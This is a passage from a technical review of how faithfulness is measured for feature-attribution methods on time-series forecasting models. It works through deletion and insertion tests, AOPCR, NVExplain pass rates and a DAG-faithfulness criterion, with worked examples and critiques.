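Suppose actual sales were 90 and the standard deviation of sales was 25. The table shows several ways to score the same removals.

| Removed input | New forecast | Signed drop | Absolute change | Relative change | Change in standard deviations | Rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20% | 0.8 | 0 |
| Last week's slump | 120 | −20 | 20 | 20% | 0.8 | 20 |
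| Both | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The signed drop penalises an attribution for ranking the slump highly. Absolute change treats the slump and the promotion equally, but misses them when their effects cancel. The rise in error depends on the actual outcome, so the promotion gets no credit, because the forecast was just as wrong without it.

Relative change depends on where the scale puts zero. A forecast of 1 °C that moves by half a degree has changed by 50%, but in kelvin the same change is about 0.2%. Measuring the change in standard deviations avoids this problem.

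When the score is the absolute change in the forecast, a good attribution should make the deletion curve rise quickly. The insertion curve should fall quickly, because it measures the remaining distance to the original forecast.

Hama and colleagues keep the sign of each attribution and order the inputs twice, once to raise the output as fast as possible and once to lower it. They compare each curve with a straight line between its two ends, because neither end has to be near zero. If the inputs don't interact, a random order scores zero on average against this line. In the four-point example, where points 2 and 3 are redundant, the curve for a random removal order lies above the line by an average area of 0.17, so the line can't replace a random control.

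### An early version of AOPC for forecasts

Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020), in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, adapted AOPC, the average drop in score during deletion. They called the result AOPCR, where R stands for "regression". Early and colleagues later used the same abbreviation for a different score, in which R stands for "random". For horizon τ, the forecasting version is

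AOPCRτ = 1/K · Σ [Fτ(X) − Fτ(X without its top k inputs)], summing over k = 1, …, K.

The final score is an average over all horizons. Ozyegen and colleagues replaced removed values with random draws from the same feature and averaged over many draws. They scored positive and negative attributions separately, so that inputs that raise the forecast don't cancel those that lower it.

Their second score, the ablation percentage threshold (APT), is the share of inputs that an evaluator must remove before the forecast changes by 10%. A lower score is better, and the score is 100% if the forecast never changes that much.

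The tests used data on hourly electricity use and daily sales at Rossmann drugstores, with forecasts of 12 steps. The table shows the results for a recurrent network in the positive direction. "Omission" replaces one value at a time with its series mean and records the change.

| Method | Electricity AOPCR (higher is better) | Electricity APT (lower) | Rossmann AOPCR | Rossmann APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
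| Random | 0.000 | 52% | 0.000 | 36% |
| Omission | 0.086 | 13% | 0.085 | 9% |
| SHAP | 0.114 | 14% | 0.095 | 12% |

SHAP scored better on AOPCR, and omission scored better on APT. AOPCR used only the top ten inputs, about 1% of the electricity window. Because the sales and electricity values run from 0 to 1, an average drop of 0.114 suggests that many forecasts passed the 10% threshold within those ten inputs. The average APT of 14% therefore probably comes largely from a minority of forecasts that hardly changed. For example, the average would be 14% if 87% of forecasts passed after 1% of the inputs and the rest never passed.

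### When the latest value dominates

The simplest forecasting model repeats the last observation at every horizon. More complex models often rely heavily on recent values too, so a deletion test can be too easy to pass.

In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) tested attributions for a weather model that predicts six hours ahead. The network has a direct connection that copies the target's latest value to the output, so any ranking that put this value first would look faithful. They therefore never removed it. They removed other inputs in the order given by Integrated Gradients, in random order and in order of size, and measured the absolute change in the forecast in standard deviations. They concluded that Integrated Gradients identified the inputs that drove the forecasts, not just the largest ones. However, the test suits Integrated Gradients, since both replace inputs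 with average conditions.

A variable's most recent values are not always the most important inputs to its forecast. During Hurricane Laura, the weather model's temperature forecast relied mainly on the same temperature field from six hours earlier, but the latest precipitation field was not among the top ten inputs to its precipitation forecast.

*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova et al., 2026) computes a separate attribution for every combination of input time, feature and forecast horizon. It tests three kinds of model on climate, electrical and exchange-rate data, with 24 input steps numbered from 0 (oldest) to 23 (most recent). The average position of the importance was between 11.4 and 14.3, close to the midpoint of 11.5, and no kind of model consistently relied on more recent inputs than the others.

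Some attributions measure how much each input reduces the squared error, so an analyst can compute them only after the outcome is known. In a deletion test that also used squared error, ranking inputs by these signed attributions beat ranking them by the effect of removing one value at a time in 26 of 27 runs. The advantage disappeared when the gaps were filled with values predicted from the remaining inputs instead of with averages.

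### Infidelity and sensitivity for forecasts

The infidelity formula applies to forecasts unchanged, because f can be the forecast at one horizon. Infidelity is then in squared forecast units, so horizons where the forecast changes more can dominate an average across horizons.

*TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati and colleagues, 2023) measures faithfulness as the correlation between the change in the forecast and the change in the sum of the attributions, instead of using a squared error. To perturb a series, the method separates it into a smooth trend and a remainder, shuffles blocks of the remainder and adds the trend back. This disturbs the series less than independent noise at each point.

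This score is of little use for judging how an attribution divides credit among features. SHAP values add up to the difference between a model's prediction and a base value. Raykar and colleagues compute them on a simpler substitute model trained to reproduce the forecaster's predictions. Apart from changes in the base value, the score therefore measures how closely the substitute's predictions match the forecaster's. Moving credit from one feature to another would not change it.

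Their sensitivity score is the average change in the attribution, rather than the maximum, and it depends on the scale of the data. Testing the attributions on forecasting models with known rules is more convincing. For a model that repeats sales from 52 weeks earlier, most of the attribution correctly went to that week.

### The sales-forecasting study

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, September 2026) tests attributions for a convolutional network trained on 174,685 grocery series, each for one item in one store. The network uses 90 days of sales and promotions to predict the next 16 days of sales. Kechyn drew 30 series at random and compared removing inputs in order of attribution with removing them in random order. The gap is the difference between the two resulting curves, and a positive gap favors the attribution.

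| | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 0.217 | 0.271 |
| Standard deviation between series | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| p-value | 0.00003 | 0.003 |
| Range of mean gaps over five seeds | 0.216–0.263 | 0.269–0.284 |

Deletion was significant at p < 0.001 and insertion at p < 0.01 on all five seeds. The seeds changed the background data that the SHAP estimator used, so the results show that this choice hardly matters, but they don't come from five independent samples of series.

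A random sample of 30 series can support a conclusion about the average of all 174,685. The published figures give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.13 to 0.31 for the mean deletion gap, so for this network and this replacement value, the attribution order very probably beats a random order on average.

The gap for a single series is much less certain. If the gaps follow a bell curve, a 95% range for the deletion gap of one new series is about −0.28 to 0.72. Roughly 18% of series would have a negative deletion gap and 27% a negative insertion gap. Testing 3,000 series would make the p-values far smaller but leave these shares about the same. Kechyn likewise warns against concluding that every series is explained equally well.

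A shop manager who wants to rely on the attribution for one item should run the test on that item and compare the attribution's removal order with many random ones. A good result would show only that the attribution beats chance. Removing the most recent days first might also beat chance, but the study didn't test that order.

The study also proposes a way to divide a forecast between groups of inputs, such as trend and promotions. It starts from an emptied input, restores one group at a time and credits each group with the resulting change. The contributions always sum to the forecast, but their sizes depend on the order in which the groups are restored. In the four-point example, whichever of points 2 and 3 is restored first gets 0.8 and the other gets nothing. The deletion and insertion tests appear to have used rankings from the SHAP estimator, so their p-values don't support this division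 into groups.

### NVExplain and its pass rates

Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, published in August 2026, score each horizon as a pass or a fail. They replace the top-ranked past time steps, or lags, with the channel's mean. A horizon passes if

- the forecast's relative change is at least α, and
- its absolute change is at least γ times the change from removing random and bottom-ranked lags, with γ above 1.

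The second condition adds a control to the test. Li and colleagues don't report the values of α and γ, or how many lags they replaced, so the pass rates are hard to compare with those of other studies. They tested MOMENT, a general-purpose forecasting model, over 72 horizons. Their own method, "Flow", uses changes in the model's internal representation as the input window moves forward. TimeSHAP adapts SHAP to sequences.

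| Share of horizons passed | Random | Attention | Integrated Gradients | TimeSHAP | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 (electrical equipment) | 13.9% | 21.8% | 83.8% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Exchange rates | 17.3% | 13.3% | 83.8% | 67.6% | 88.9% |
| Influenza-like illness | 17.0% | 15.6% | 76.1% | 44.4% | 67.1% |
| Weather | 7.4% | 54.2% | 48.5% | 64.8% | 96.3% |

Attention weights, which a network uses to combine information from different time steps, did little better than random on ETTh1 and slightly worse on two other datasets. Their much higher score on Weather, 54.2%, conflicts with another of the study's measures. When Li and colleagues removed the lags with the most attention first, the forecast changed by 0.092 on average, slightly less than the 0.097 from removing those with the least attention first. A random ranking gave only 0.026. One possible reason both orders had a larger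 effect than random is that attention ranks neighbouring lags together, so both remove long runs of the series, which changes the forecast more than scattered gaps do.

Flow has the best or joint best pass rate on three datasets, but its formula raises a problem. The score for lag j at horizon h is

S(j, h) = Σ m(a)·w(a, h), summing over a = 0, …, j − 1,

where m(a) is the size of a change in the internal representation and w(a, h) is a positive weight. No term can be negative, so the score can never fall as j increases. Apart from ties, the formula therefore ranks the lags in the same order for every series and horizon, whatever the model has learned.

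In the published map for Weather, the most important lags are the recent ones, which suggests that the method in effect ranked lags from newest to oldest. If so, the high pass rates show that recent values matter to MOMENT, but not that analysing its internal representation added anything. A control that removes the newest lags first would have tested this explanation.

### Dependence between inputs

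Past values usually predict one another, so an input can be informative about a forecast even if the model doesn't use it. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (preprint, July 2026) argues that many attribution methods confuse being informative with being used. The paper uses "marginal influence" to mean how much the expected forecast changes when we learn the value of one input and nothing else.

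Suppose yesterday's value is X1 and today's is X2 = 0.5·X1 + noise. Model A uses X2 as its forecast and ignores X1. Model B uses X2 − X1. If X1 is one unit higher, the expected forecast rises by 0.5 in model A and falls by 0.5 in model B. The preprint's measure ignores the sign, so X1 gets the same score in both models.

It proposes a criterion called DAG-faithfulness, named after directed acyclic graphs, which are networks of arrows without loops. The first graph has an arrow from an input to a forecast if the input still provides information about that forecast once all other inputs and forecasts are known. An evaluator turns an attribution into a second graph by drawing an arrow for every score above a threshold. The attribution is DAG-faithful if both graphs imply the same independences.

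This leads to two requirements. Models that agree on all realistic inputs must get the same attributions, and an input that adds nothing once the others are known must get an attribution of zero. The preprint tested both on small models with two inputs. In the third model below, X2 is always an exact multiple of X1, and an extra term equals zero whenever this holds.

| Score for X1 | Model ignores X1 (should be 0) | Model uses X1 (should be above 0) | Extra term is always zero on real data (should be 0) |
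|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

KernelSHAP's correct zero in the first column conflicts with the preprint's theorem. According to its proof, SHAP credits X1 in such a case whether it fills in missing inputs independently or from their correlations. But if SHAP fills them in independently, changing X1 can't change the output of a model that ignores it, so X1's Shapley value is zero. The argument works only against versions that use the correlations. FIT, which fills gaps with realistic values, makes the opposite error, missing an input the model uses.

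Whether the scores in the third column are errors depends on the question being asked. The extra term never affects the forecast on ordinary data. But if the sensor for X1 fails, the relationship no longer holds and the term changes the forecast, so an engineer planning for failures would want to know about it.

Checking DAG-faithfulness requires a statistical test of conditional independence for every input-forecast pair. For Kechyn's network, with 180 inputs and 16 horizons, that means 2,880 tests per series, each conditioned on the other 179 inputs. The evaluator must also choose a reference dataset and a threshold. The preprint suggests starting with synthetic data and simple models whose graphs are known, and counting the arrows that differ. On real data, it suggests checking that the forecast stays the same when an input without an arrow changes and the other inputs stay fixed.

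The criterion can miss important inputs when they are redundant. If X2 is an exact multiple of X1, neither adds information once the other is known, so neither gets an arrow, even if the forecast depends entirely on them. The graph also shows only whether an input matters, not how much, so an attribution can get all the arrows right and still rank a trivial input above a crucial one.

Conditioning on the other forecasts can also hide an input's influence. If a model repeats today's value at every horizon, knowing one forecast reveals all the others. By the preprint's definition, today's value then gets no arrow to any horizon, although changing it would change every forecast. The preprint leaves open how to handle dependence between horizons and how to construct an attribution method that meets both requirements.
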